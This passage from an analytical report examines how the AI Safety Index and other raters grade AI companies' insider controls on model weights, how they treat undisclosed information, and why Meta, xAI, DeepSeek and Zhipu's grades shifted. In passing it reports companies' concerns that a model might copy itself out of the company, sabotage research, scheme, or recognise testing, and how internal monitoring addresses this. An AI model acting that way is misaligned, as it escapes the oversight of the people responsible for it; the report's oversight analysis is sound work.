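The third indicator also covers the company's record, not just its promises. The experts found Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. No comparable evidence exists for insider controls, where breaches are harder for outsiders to discover.

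### What the institute admits it cannot assess

The Future of Life Institute writes in the index's limitations section that it cannot assess "cybersecurity investments to protect model weights" because companies rarely disclose them. Instead, it looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks their models pose.

The index's risk assessment results are a poor substitute for a rating of insider controls. A company might run excellent tests of whether its model can help a criminal break into a bank, and still let any engineer download the weights. The tests would count in its favour under risk assessment, but the index has no indicator devoted to engineers' access to the weights.

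The institute made a similar choice for its indicator on dangerous-capability tests, which focuses on models released to outsiders because too little is known about internal use. The experts did comment on this gap. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, and it admitted that outsiders had finished testing only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

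The institute says it designed its indicators around what companies disclose and concentrated on areas where it could find meaningful differences between them. This is practical, since an indicator on which every company scores zero would not help rank them, a problem AI Lab Watch had with its security category. But the approach barely penalises secrecy when the whole industry practises it. If no company explains how it protects its weights, for example, the subject mostly drops out of the index.

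The institute also states that it can't verify individual companies' claims and must assume that official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation. Elsewhere in the report, it describes commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The experts can mark a company down when they know that its conduct contradicts its statements, as they did with Meta's whistleblowing record, but they would rarely know this about security.

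### What happens when a company ignores the survey

The institute emailed its survey to the companies on 20 April 2026. Of its 35 questions, 16 are about whistleblowing and three are about internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of its models. Others cover external testing and companies' safety teams and practices.

Five companies replied to the 2026 survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Zhipu. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had taken part in earlier editions. The previous survey also had five participants, a turnout that *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called "a win for transparency".

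The companies' survey answers on internal deployment vary in how specific they are. Anthropic called its approach "nuanced" and "rigorous" and said its safeguards depended on the product, the filter and the type of harm, which tells an outsider very little. OpenAI explained that internal use becomes riskier as models get better at hacking, because a model might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. Zhipu gave the most concrete answer on logging. The index's summary of Meta under the internal monitoring indicator draws only on the company's framework, even though Meta completed the survey.

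A company that doesn't answer the survey loses the chance to fill gaps in the evidence. It can also lose credit for information sharing, because taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators on that topic. That loss is probably small, at 1.7% of the overall score if the expert weights all ten indicators equally.

When a company does not answer the index's survey, the experts have less evidence, which could affect its grade. Zhipu reported having a safety centre with at least ten technical staff, and the experts raised its grade for safety frameworks slightly because it had a dedicated team. They did the same for Alibaba Cloud, which had not answered the survey, so companies can also get this credit from public information. But DeepSeek neither answered the survey nor had a public framework, so the experts had almost no information about how it manages risk.

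### How the grading sheets record silence

The institute's staff don't use one label for missing information. They wrote "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek on tests for biological and chemical risks. They wrote that they had found no public plan for internal monitoring. They marked many of the cells for DeepSeek and Zhipu "Not applicable" in the domain on safety frameworks.

The last label, "Not applicable," is misleading. One of the DeepSeek cells with that label covers audits of how a company manages risk, which would make as much sense at DeepSeek as at Meta. Meta has not described an audit function in its framework either, but its cell records the absence. An expert who took "Not applicable" literally might ignore the missing audit at DeepSeek while counting it against Meta.

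The effect of missing evidence also depends on each domain's grading scale. For safety frameworks, an F means a company has no credible framework, so a company can fail by publishing nothing. For current harms, an F means widespread safety failures and serious uncontrolled harms, so an expert who followed that scale strictly would need evidence of actual failures before giving an F.

Where DeepSeek and Zhipu had no framework, the staff sometimes filled the cell with joint commitments the companies had signed. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under a government ministry, published these in 2024. Signatories agree to put someone in charge of AI safety, test their infrastructure for weaknesses, encrypt operational data and control access to it. The commitment to control access is the closest to an insider control, but it concerns operational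 data.

Beside these entries, the institute notes that the commitments "are just for reference". It doesn't say whether the experts should give credit for them. Some did, which slightly raised the scores of companies that had signed the commitments but had no frameworks. One expert dismissed the commitments as generic.

The staff were also inconsistent about which commitments they listed. Zhipu and Mistral had both signed the Seoul commitments, which mention "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". That passage appears in Mistral's column of the grading sheet but not in Zhipu's, where the staff listed only the Chinese commitments. The Seoul commitments have their own indicator under information sharing, but an expert grading safety frameworks would not have seen in Zhipu's column that the company had made this promise.

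### Experts who read the same gap differently

The Future of Life Institute reports that its experts disagreed about missing evidence on governance. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral. Others pointed out that these companies had no reported cases of whistleblowing or retaliation. The institute says the lack of reported cases neither shows accountability nor counts as a documented failure.

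A lack of scandals is reassuring at a company that journalists investigate closely and whose former employees speak freely, but less so at one that outsiders know little about. Meta had a whistleblowing policy that experts could assess and a public record that they could hold against it, whereas DeepSeek had neither.

All three companies still received an F for governance. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the more generous experts raised the scores behind those letter grades.

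### The summary of Chinese regulation

The Chinese government sets many of the rules that American companies write for themselves, so an index that relies on voluntary policies and public documents may underrate DeepSeek and Zhipu. The institute acknowledges that a fair comparison is difficult. As in an earlier edition, its grading sheets include a summary of Chinese regulation so that experts don't judge Chinese companies by American and European assumptions. One of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing.

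The summary separates five kinds of official document by how strongly they influence companies:

| Type | Effect on companies |
|---|---|
| National laws and rules | Binding, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and possible suspension of a service |
| Local rules | Binding but mostly promotional; companies mainly risk losing subsidies and other benefits |
| Voluntary technical standards | Not binding alone, but regulators use some of them to judge whether a company has obeyed the law |
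| Drafts | No legal force, but they show companies what to prepare for |
| Policy guidance | No legal force, but alignment can affect access to subsidies and government contracts |

This helps an expert who might otherwise dismiss a Chinese standard because it is officially voluntary. For example, companies use one such standard in the security assessments that binding rules require before they can offer a generative AI service. A company that ignores the standard could face penalties under those rules.

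The summary helps DeepSeek and Zhipu less in the domains most relevant here. On risk assessment, the institute found no binding national rules that explicitly address the most severe risks from advanced AI. Shenzhen requires companies to assess high-risk applications in advance, but its regulation doesn't apply to Zhipu, which is in Beijing, or DeepSeek, which is in Zhejiang province. On risk treatment, the institute again found no binding rules that applied, and its summary mentions no standard on who may access model weights. An expert could reasonably conclude that Chinese regulation explains why the companies publish few voluntary policies, but not that it makes up for the missing policies.

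The summary also does not change the standards, which the institute tells experts to treat as absolute and apply equally wherever a company is based. Three of the indicators on information sharing cover reporting to the G7, signing the European Union's code and following the Seoul commitments, but no indicator covers the Chinese commitments that DeepSeek and Zhipu signed.

The experts seem to have given the Chinese companies some credit for regulation. The institute writes that Zhipu's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". But it also criticises Zhipu for deferring to that regulation, calling this "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. It makes both comments in identical words about DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, so they are little evidence of how the experts weighed each company's situation.

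The criticism that the index judges Chinese companies by Western standards therefore still holds in part. It is strongest for indicators based on whether a company has signed particular documents or published a framework in a particular form. It is much weaker for insider controls, because an employee can steal model weights as easily in Beijing as in California. Zhipu had no Western-style framework but still described its internal logs when the institute asked.

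## The index's grades for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's score in the AI Safety Index rose, while the scores of xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu fell. Meta started answering the institute's survey in that time and xAI stopped, but this may not explain the changes in their scores. DeepSeek answered neither survey and its score fell slightly more than xAI's, while Zhipu's score fell even though it answered both.

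The table compares the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. Both cover all four companies and use almost the same indicators. The first edition, in 2024, rated six companies, and the second, in summer 2025, rated seven.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Governance | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
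| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+, then C- | D, then D+ | Second time only |
| Zhipu | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- both times | D, then F | Both times |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+, then D | D, then F | First time only |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F both times | D, then F | Neither time |

In the winter edition, only 0.15 of a point separated the four companies, so their order meant very little. By the summer, Meta was 0.85 of a point ahead of DeepSeek. All four were still far behind Anthropic, which came first with 2.66.

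### Meta

Of the eight companies rated in both editions, only Meta's score rose. Its grades improved in four of the six domains, most of all in information sharing, where it went from D- to D+. Its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-, and it got an F for existential safety both times.

By the 2026 review, Meta had published a longer safety framework and, the Future of Life Institute reports, had run more internal and external tests of its models. Outside evaluators got access to several variants of its Muse Spark model before release. The reviewers praised the framework's "strong threat modeling" but found it inadequate on chemical and biological risks. They also objected that Meta had not disclosed its thresholds, had narrowed the range of risks it covers and had given its board no stated power over releases.

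Meta's framework grade rose from D+ to C- even though the new version dropped the promise to stop developing a critical-risk model. The reviewers criticised this change but seem to have given more weight to the new version's extra detail.

The survey answers mattered most for whistleblowing. Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy but doesn't link to it, so outsiders can't read the policy. In the survey, Meta gave details of the policy and said it was developing further procedures for reporting AI risks. The institute's staff scored 29 aspects of each company's policy from 0 to 10, and gave a 0 wherever they had no information. Meta averaged 4.7, and Anthropic had the highest average, 5.7.

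| What the policy should provide | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several ways to report misconduct | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidentiality for the person reporting | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A separate channel for complaints about senior executives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A statement that non-disparagement agreements can't block safety reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting poor cybersecurity or risk management | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
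| **Average of all 29** | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Protection for reporting poor cybersecurity is the closest of these to insider controls. For example, Meta's policy, as Meta describes it, would protect an engineer who reported that anyone on the team could copy the weights of an unreleased model.

Under Meta's new procedures for AI risks, every report eventually goes to a group that includes the Chief AI Officer, who also approves the release of new models. An employee who thinks the officer released a model too early would therefore be complaining partly to that same officer. Meta scored zero for having a separate channel for reports about executives, which suggests that it has not described an alternative.

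Unlike most zeros in these ratings, Meta's zero on non-disparagement agreements is backed by a documented case. An emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or criticising the company. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta started the proceedings, claiming that she had broken an agreement she signed when she left. Her lawyer says the restriction keeps him from promoting the book too. The institute also notes that America's labour relations board had found some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegal.

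The reviewers cited this case as a reason for marking Meta down on governance. Wynn-Williams worked on public policy and the dispute is about a book, so the case isn't evidence about the security of model weights. But an engineer who signed a similar agreement might hesitate to tell a journalist that Meta's access controls were poor. Enforcing such agreements makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether a company's security works.

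Meta listed an AI Security Team in its survey response, alongside a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, but the grading sheet does not give the security team's duties or size. The sheet also records Meta's safety framework as "substantially implemented", meaning most of its policies, processes or technical safeguards are fully in operation. This is probably Meta's own assessment, since Anthropic's entry uses the same wording and cites Anthropic's survey response. A framework could meet that description even if its measures against insiders were unfinished.

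Meta's score for current harms fell for reasons unrelated to missing information. One reviewer called the company "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a jury finding of $375 million. The institute also mentions incidents with sexual companion chatbots. Without that fall, Meta's overall score would have risen by about 0.1 more.

### xAI

xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh. It lost most in governance, where it went from D to F, and in information sharing, where it went from C to D.

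The reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research. They thought its framework had some useful thresholds, but it named no one with the authority to act on them and no body to advise, audit or oversee the company. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

Other grades were based on documented conduct. xAI got an F for current harms after reports that its chatbot Grok produced large amounts of child sexual abuse material and that people used it to create fake nude images of others, including minors. On governance, the grading sheet records that xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, in May 2024 but continued to claim that status in court.

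xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey, so the institute's staff scored its whistleblowing policy on its 2025 answers. In those, xAI had explained who oversees whistleblowing, what employees can report and how it protects them from retaliation. xAI averaged only 1.0, but without the old answers it would probably have scored close to zero.

SaferAI had ranked xAI above Meta on protecting employees who report problems, but it had not scored the survey response or the newer framework in which Meta gave its details.

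The grading sheets also contain the best evidence of a failed insider control at any of the four companies. In February 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape how it answers, and Grok began to censor political content. In May 2025, another unauthorised change led it to make racially charged statements. The institute does not say who made the changes, but editing a live chatbot's instructions normally requires access to the company's internal systems, and two-person approval is meant to prevent unauthorised edits of this kind.

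The institute lists both incidents under system prompt transparency, an indicator of whether companies publish these instructions. xAI began publishing them after the second incident, so it may have earned credit on the same indicator that lists its control failure. The governance grading sheet does not include the incidents, and none of the reviewers' published comments on xAI mention them.

That governance sheet also describes a leak by insiders in July 2025, when anonymous employees released internal documents and messages about "Project Skippy", for which xAI had asked more than 200 staff to record their faces and conversations to train Grok. The institute treats the leak as a sign that employees were uneasy about how xAI would use the recordings. The leak also shows that staff could get confidential documents and messages out of the company, although they are much easier to leak than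 model weights.

### DeepSeek

Most of DeepSeek's low grades reflect missing evidence. Besides the missing framework and monitoring plan, the institute found no whistleblowing policy. It also found no reports of retaliation, leaks or disputes over confidentiality agreements. DeepSeek scored zero on all 29 whistleblowing items because the index gives no points when there is no information.

The reviewers did not apply the same rule when they chose their grades. DeepSeek's overall score of 0.47 is the average of six domains, so its domain scores add up to 6 × 0.47, or 2.82. It got a D- in current harms and another in information sharing. If the institute rounds down, as its figures suggest, each D- is worth between 0.7 and 1.0, and the two together supply between 1.4 and 2.0 points. The remaining points must come from the four domains in which DeepSeek got an F:

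(2.82 − 2.0) ÷ 4 = 0.21

(2.82 − 1.4) ÷ 4 = 0.36

DeepSeek's Fs were therefore worth between 0.21 and 0.36 on average. They would have been worth 0 if every reviewer had given it an F in those domains, so at least one reviewer must have given DeepSeek a D- or better in a domain where it had published very little.

DeepSeek's grade for current harms is better evidence than its other grades, because outsiders can test its models whether or not the company answers questions. The institute reports that DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse than the other companies on safety benchmarks. DeepSeek also releases its model weights and copies saved partway through training. Outside researchers can learn a lot about the model from these, but they can't learn who at DeepSeek could have altered it before release.

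The institute reports American allegations that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud support China's military. It says that Zhipu and Alibaba publicly deny this. It mentions no denial from DeepSeek, though that is not evidence that the allegation is true.

Alibaba Cloud got a D- for governance and DeepSeek got an F, although the reviewers criticised Alibaba for retaliation and DeepSeek had no reported retaliation. In 2021, Alibaba Cloud's parent company fired an employee who had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, and ten others who had spread word of the case internally. The reviewers could still credit Alibaba's published code of ethics, which promises not to retaliate, even though its conduct had contradicted the code.

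Meta scored higher still, with a D+, despite enforcing an agreement that silences a former employee. In this domain, a company with a policy and a bad record could score higher than a company that outsiders know nothing about.

In the winter, the Future of Life Institute credited DeepSeek with some progress, writing that the company's employees had become more outspoken about risks from advanced AI and that it had helped set standards. The institute advised DeepSeek to publish a basic framework and a whistleblowing policy and to complete the survey. DeepSeek had done none of these by June 2026, and the summer edition lists no progress for it.

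### Zhipu

Zhipu gave the most specific survey answers on insider controls of the four companies. In addition to keeping a log of everything staff ask its models and everything the models answer, it told the institute that it:

- retains the logs for at least 30 days;
- analyses all internal use for abnormal activity, including harmful use and unexpected actions by the AI;
- monitors outputs live and automatically edits or regenerates suspicious ones.

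Zhipu claims to check its logs for harmful use as well as keep them, and harmful use presumably includes misuse by employees. Thirty days is a fairly short minimum for keeping logs, because if an employee misused a model in March and a colleague became suspicious in June, the log might already be gone.

Zhipu's process for managing the risks of internal use covers models that recognise when someone is testing them, scheme, do AI research or help with cyberattacks. It does not cover theft of the weights. Zhipu's answers also leave out who can copy the weights and whether copying them requires a second person's approval.

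The institute lists incident response and measures against threats from internal use among Zhipu's strengths, and it calls the company more transparent than its Chinese peers. Zhipu still got an F for existential safety, the domain that covers internal monitoring. In the grading sheet's entry on Zhipu's monitoring, the institute first says that it found no public plan, then lists the survey answers.

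Zhipu's answers may have helped it in a way that its letter grades don't show. The calculation used for DeepSeek puts the average of Zhipu's three Fs (risk assessment, existential safety and governance) between 0.33 and 0.63. That is probably higher than DeepSeek's average, though the ranges overlap slightly.

On governance, Zhipu skipped the survey's section on whistleblowing and, like DeepSeek, scored zero on all 29 items. It is reasonable to read more into Zhipu's gap than DeepSeek's, because Zhipu answered other parts of the survey in detail. It may have no whistleblowing policy, or it may have one that it expected to score badly. The institute had advised it in the winter to establish and publish a policy.

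The survey also asked about a strategy for extreme risks. Zhipu replied that it had an internal strategy but no explicit public one, because the field was changing quickly and many solutions were still uncertain. It endorsed the principles that models should reason in ways humans can follow and that developers should avoid training methods that encourage models to hide their reasoning. Zhipu's chief executive had also signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. No leader at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek had signed it.

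Zhipu's biggest loss was in risk assessment, where it fell from D+ to F. The institute says only that Zhipu and several other companies offered "little to no substance to assess". In the winter, the institute had praised Zhipu for letting outside evaluators publish their findings without censorship. Zhipu made up some of the loss in current harms, where its grade rose from D to C-.

### Did the survey move the grades?

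If the survey explained the changes, companies with the same survey history should have changed similarly. The table includes Alibaba Cloud because, like DeepSeek, it answered neither survey.

| Company | Winter survey | Summer survey | Governance | Information sharing | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | Yes | D to D+ | D- to D+ | +0.22 |
| xAI | Yes | No | D to F | C to D | -0.52 |
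| Zhipu | Yes | Yes | D to F | C- to D | -0.24 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | D to F | C- to D- | -0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D+ to D- | D+ to D | -0.11 |

The survey should matter most in governance and information sharing, because it includes questions on whistleblowing and companies get credit for taking part. xAI lost a full grade point in each domain after it stopped answering, but that may not be the reason for the drop. DeepSeek, which answered neither time, also lost a full point in each. Zhipu, which answered both times, lost the same amount in governance and slightly less in information sharing.

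This makes it hard to blame xAI's fall on the survey. The institute had also reused xAI's old answers on whistleblowing, so the reviewers still had that evidence.

Taking part also adds little directly to the overall score. With equal weights it adds at most 0.07, which would account for about a third of Meta's gain and an eighth of xAI's loss.

The indirect gain could have been larger, because Meta's survey answers gave the reviewers a whistleblowing policy to assess. Judging by its letter grades, Meta's improvements in governance and information sharing added about 0.15 to its overall score. Even if the survey produced all of that gain, which is unlikely, it would not explain Meta's better grades for its framework and risk assessment.

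Meta's decision to answer the survey may also reflect a wider change at the company. The reviewers noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership. New leaders who wanted a better reputation for safety might answer a survey, write a longer framework and commission more tests within a few months. Meta's score could then have risen by a similar amount even if it hadn't answered the survey.

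Five companies are too few to measure the effect of answering, but the comparison shows that grades do not always rise when companies answer and fall when they stay silent.

### Other explanations

New documents explain part of Meta's rise. DeepSeek's fall must have another cause, since the company had no framework in either edition. Incidents clearly affected some grades. The summer edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to the current harms domain. Meta's grade in that domain fell by 0.6 of a point, which is consistent with the reviewers' comments on children's safety.

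However, the new indicators can't account for much of the 0.52 fall in xAI's overall score, because it already had an F for current harms in the winter. If an F covers scores up to 0.7, falling to zero in that domain would have lowered the overall score by at most 0.7 ÷ 6, or about 0.12.

Companies' newer models may also have affected the results. For example, the summer edition assessed xAI's Grok 4.1, which came out too late for the winter one. If a company published test results for one model but not for the next, its risk assessment grade would fall even if its policies stayed the same. The institute does not describe any such change at DeepSeek or Zhipu.

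The review panel also changed, from eight experts for the winter edition to seven for the summer one. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley left, and Robert Trager of Oxford joined. Newman directs an AI security programme at a cybersecurity research centre, so the panel lost the member whose job was closest to security.

Replacing one expert can change a company's grade because each expert grades only some of the domains. Suppose four experts grade a company's governance and give it a C, two Ds and an F, for an average of 1.0, which is a D. If the expert who gave the C leaves and the replacement gives an F, the average falls to 0.5, which is an F. Without the individual grades, outsiders can't check whether anything like this happened to xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu.

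The summer edition also added passages from American state laws to the grading sheets. California and Illinois, for instance, require large AI developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The institute told the experts to treat these laws as context, not as a grading standard. But an expert who had just read about this requirement might judge a company with no known reporting policy more harshly, and all three companies that fell to an F in governance had weak or missing policies.

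Both editions included a summary of Chinese regulation, so the summary doesn't explain the changes well. It may have raised Zhipu's and DeepSeek's scores slightly in each. Mistral, a European company that also had no framework and didn't answer the survey, scored 0.33, a little below DeepSeek's 0.47, so any advantage the summary gave DeepSeek over Mistral was probably small.

The reviewers' standards seem to have shifted, and xAI's framework is the best evidence. For the summer edition, the experts read the August 2025 version, which was outdated by then but had been current when the institute collected evidence for the winter edition. The domain had the same four indicators in both editions, yet xAI's grade fell from D+ to D, so the experts were probably judging the same document more harshly. If they also became stricter about missing documents, DeepSeek could have lost points without disclosing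 any less than before.

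## Whether silence should count as absence

Companies decide what to publish about themselves, and the Future of Life Institute admits that this makes it hard to "distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". All the raters have this problem, but they handle it differently.

| What the rater does | Where | What happens to a company that published nothing |
|---|---|---|
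| Scores silence as absence | The review of the UK summit policies, the White House study, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, AI Lab Watch, and SaferAI for gaps in a framework | It scores the same as a company with no controls |
| Leaves it to reviewers | The Future of Life Institute's index | Its grade depends on what each expert assumes |
| Asks the company | The Future of Life Institute's survey and the Transparency Index's requests for reports | It can fill the gaps by answering |
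| Does not rate the company | SaferAI, for companies without a framework | It gets no score |

Raters can ask companies for undisclosed information, but some companies don't answer, so the raters still have to decide whether to count silence as absence. The Transparency Index gives zero for anything still missing, while the Future of Life Institute lets its experts decide how to treat those gaps.

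### A company with ten insider controls

In a hypothetical case, a rater checks a company for ten insider controls, such as background checks, usage logs and two-person approval for copying weights. The company says publicly that it has two of them and lacks one. It doesn't mention the other seven.

If the rater scores silence as absence, the company gets 2 out of 10, or 20%. If the rater leaves out the seven unmentioned controls, the company gets 2 out of 3, or 67%. The second score is more than three times the first, although the evidence is the same.

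The company said that it has two of the ten controls and admitted that it lacks one, so if it was honest, its true score is between 2/10 and 9/10.

A panel of reviewers would have to guess how many of the seven unmentioned controls the company has. If three reviewers guessed none, two and four, they would score it 2/10, 4/10 and 6/10, for an average of 4/10. Half of that average would come from guesses, even though it looks like a measurement.

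Now suppose the rater sends the company a survey. The company answers questions about four of the seven controls, and says it has three and lacks the fourth.

| | Before the survey | After the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed, admitted missing, unmentioned | 2, 1, 7 | 5, 2, 3 |
| Score if silence counts as absence | 2/10 | 5/10 |
| Score if the rater leaves silence out | 2/3 (67%) | 5/7 (71%) |
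| Possible true score | 2/10 to 9/10 | 5/10 to 8/10 |

The survey greatly narrows the range of possible scores, if its answers are true. A rater who refused to rate the company would have told readers less than they could learn from the company's own website.

### The general formulas

Let d be the number of controls that a company discloses, a the number it admits to lacking and s the number it doesn't mention. The total is n = d + a + s. Then:

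- Silence as absence: d / n
- Silence left out: d / (d + a)
- Lowest possible true score: d / n
- Highest possible true score: (d + s) / n

The gap between the lowest and highest possible scores is s / n, the share of controls that the company doesn't mention. For the invented company, it is 7/10.

A rater who thinks that the company has some share p of the unmentioned controls would give it:

(d + p × s) / n

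Scoring silence as absence sets p at zero. Leaving silence out may seem neutral, but it is the same as setting p at d / (d + a), which is 2/3 for the invented company:

(2 + 2/3 × 7) ÷ 10 = 0.67

The rater then assumes that the company has the same proportion of the controls it doesn't discuss as of those it discusses. This assumption is generous, because companies have more reason to mention a control they have than one they lack.

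Leaving silence out also penalizes companies for admitting gaps. If the invented company had kept quiet about its missing control, it would have scored 2/2, or 100%. Under the strict rule, it scores 2/10 whether or not it admits the gap. If the rater leaves silence out, a company that neither discloses a control nor admits lacking one can't get a score, because the formula becomes 0/0.

The formulas also show when a rater can safely rank one company above another. Company B certainly has more controls than company A only if the number B discloses is greater than the number A could possibly have:

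d(B) > d(A) + s(A)

Few comparisons pass this test. On the White House study's three indicators for protecting model weights, Microsoft scored two and Meta scored zero. Meta's zeros came from missing evidence, so it could have met anywhere from none to all three. Microsoft had disclosed more, but Meta might have had more protection than Microsoft.

### Why companies with good controls might speak up

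The strict rule has some support in economics. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a theory of sellers who know how good their product is and can stay silent about it but can't lie. In these theories, sellers with good news reveal it, so buyers are right to assume the worst about a seller who stays silent.

To see why, suppose eleven AI companies each have a different number of the ten insider controls, from none to all ten. Each can prove its number for free. Readers assume that a silent company has the average number for all the silent companies.

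1. At first nobody publishes anything, so readers assume that each company has a score of 5. The companies with 6 to 10 would look better if they published their scores, so they do.
2. The silent companies now have scores from 0 to 5, with an average of 2.5. Those with 3, 4 and 5 publish.
3. The average of the remaining three companies is 1, so the company with 2 publishes.
4. Readers now assume 0.5 for the last two, and the company with 1 publishes.
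5. Only the company with no controls is still silent, and readers correctly assume that it has none.

A rater would be justified in giving every silent company a zero only if disclosure had no downside for the companies, readers could trust what was disclosed, and the companies cared what readers thought.

A company can write that it "strictly controls insider access" whether or not it does, so readers would learn nothing if all eleven companies published that sentence. The strict rule would then reward companies for empty text unless the rater asked for details or proof. SaferAI asks for both, which is an advantage over the White House study's yes-or-no scores.

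Some companies also seem to care little about ratings. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about its survey without getting a response, according to an AFP report carried by NDTV. A company whose customers choose models by price and performance may not lose any business by ignoring a survey, even if it would have scored well.

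### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia showed that the reasoning only partly holds if disclosure is costly, for example because competitors can use the information. Readers then can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or fairly good news that isn't worth the cost of publishing. For insider controls, the main drawback of disclosure is that attackers can read it too.

If publishing harmed each of the same eleven companies as much as losing two points, a company would publish only if its score were more than two points above the average of the silent companies.

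The companies with scores of 8, 9 and 10 publish first, since even 8 − 2 = 6 is better than the average of 5. The average of the others falls to 3.5, so those with 6 and 7 publish, followed by the company with 5. The companies still silent have scores from 0 to 4, which average 2. The company with 4 would get 4 − 2 = 2 by publishing, which is no better than what readers already assume, so it stays silent and the process stops.

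A rater who gave each of these five silent companies a zero would be wrong about four of them. If the disadvantage of disclosing were four points instead of two, nine companies would stay silent, including one with eight of the ten controls.

Silence is still a bad sign in this example. With a two-point disadvantage to publishing, the silent companies average 2 controls and the companies that publish average 7.5. A rater would be justified in marking silence down, but a score of zero would be too low.

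The example also assumes that disclosure is equally risky for every company. A company that foreign intelligence agencies already target has more to lose by describing its defences, and it may have built better ones because it is a target. If the risks differ enough, some of the best-protected companies could be among those that disclose the least.

### How people read silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment on how people behave when they can withhold information. In the game, one player knew a secret number and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed it. The first player wanted the guess to be as high as possible, and the second wanted it to be accurate.

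The players with secret numbers behaved roughly as the theory predicts, disclosing favourable numbers and withholding unfavourable ones. But many guessers weren't suspicious enough when the other player said nothing, unless they got repeated feedback. Players withheld numbers largely because of how they expected the guessers to respond, and on average their expectations were right.

A VoxEU column that cites an earlier version of the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". Scoring silence as absence is a crude way to do this. Without a score of zero, many readers would probably give a silent company too much credit. They also rarely get the feedback that helped the players in the experiment, because outsiders seldom find out what controls a silent company had.

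However, the experiment doesn't show that zero is the right score, because its players had no reason to hide a high number. An AI company may have a good reason to keep a strong control secret. A label such as "no public evidence" would warn readers without implying that the control doesn't exist.

The better argument for the strict rule is that a company has more reason to disclose if it expects a zero for silence. The players withheld bad numbers because they expected lenient guesses. Companies' response to the Transparency Index in 2024 also fits this argument, since they disclosed new information when asked for reports. But a strict rule can't pressure a company that ignores its score.

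### Objections from the companies

Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. The company, which makes open models, told AFP that the index's framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, NDTV reported.

This objection would also help DeepSeek and Zhipu, and it is partly right, since nobody needs to steal an open model. But a company can publish a whistleblowing policy whether its models are open or closed. Openness also can't explain all of Mistral's low score, because Zhipu develops open models too and finished four places higher.

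Google DeepMind made a different objection, that SaferAI's ratings ignored much of its safety work. If a company has published good research but left it out of its framework, it has still been open about the work, and a zero from SaferAI means only that the rater looked at one document. Reading more documents would fix this, but it wouldn't help with controls that a company hasn't described anywhere.

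### Which controls a company can safely disclose

Security is a better reason for silence than either of these, but it applies much more to some kinds of information than to others. A useful test is whether reading the disclosure would improve an attacker's chance of success.

| Control | Fairly safe to publish | Better to keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Which groups of staff go through them | What the company looks for and what it tends to miss |
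| Limits on access | Roughly how many people can copy the weights | Their names |
| Usage logs | That the company logs all internal use and reviews the logs | Which behaviour triggers an alarm |
| Two-person approval | Which actions require it | How staff can bypass it in an emergency |

Publishing the names of people with access would give attackers a list of people to bribe or hack. An employee who knows what triggers an alarm can avoid setting it off. But telling employees only that the company logs everything mainly shows them that misuse is risky, which may deter it.

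Some details are harder to judge because publishing them could help both outsiders and a thief. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it keeps its logs for at least 30 days. If it had said exactly when it deletes them, an employee planning a theft would know how long to avoid attention. A minimum reveals less but is still useful to outsiders.

Disclosing that a control is missing is more dangerous than disclosing that it exists. Few companies would announce that they don't log internal use, and raters shouldn't want them to. But a company that lists the eight controls it has can accidentally reveal the two it lacks to attackers who know the usual ten, while a company with all ten can publish its list without revealing a gap.

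A company with gaps therefore has a security reason to keep quiet about the whole list. Its silence suggests that it lacks at least one control, but it could still have the other nine, and a rater who gave it zero would be counting those as missing too.

Counting silence as absence is easiest to defend when a criterion covers only whether a basic control exists. Raters can avoid much of the problem by writing criteria that companies can safely answer.

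### American laws that require disclosure

Silence means something different when the law requires a company to publish. Three American states have passed laws on the most capable models, and the European Union has a code that companies can sign.

| Law or code | Whom it binds | From when | What companies must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations; the strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model |
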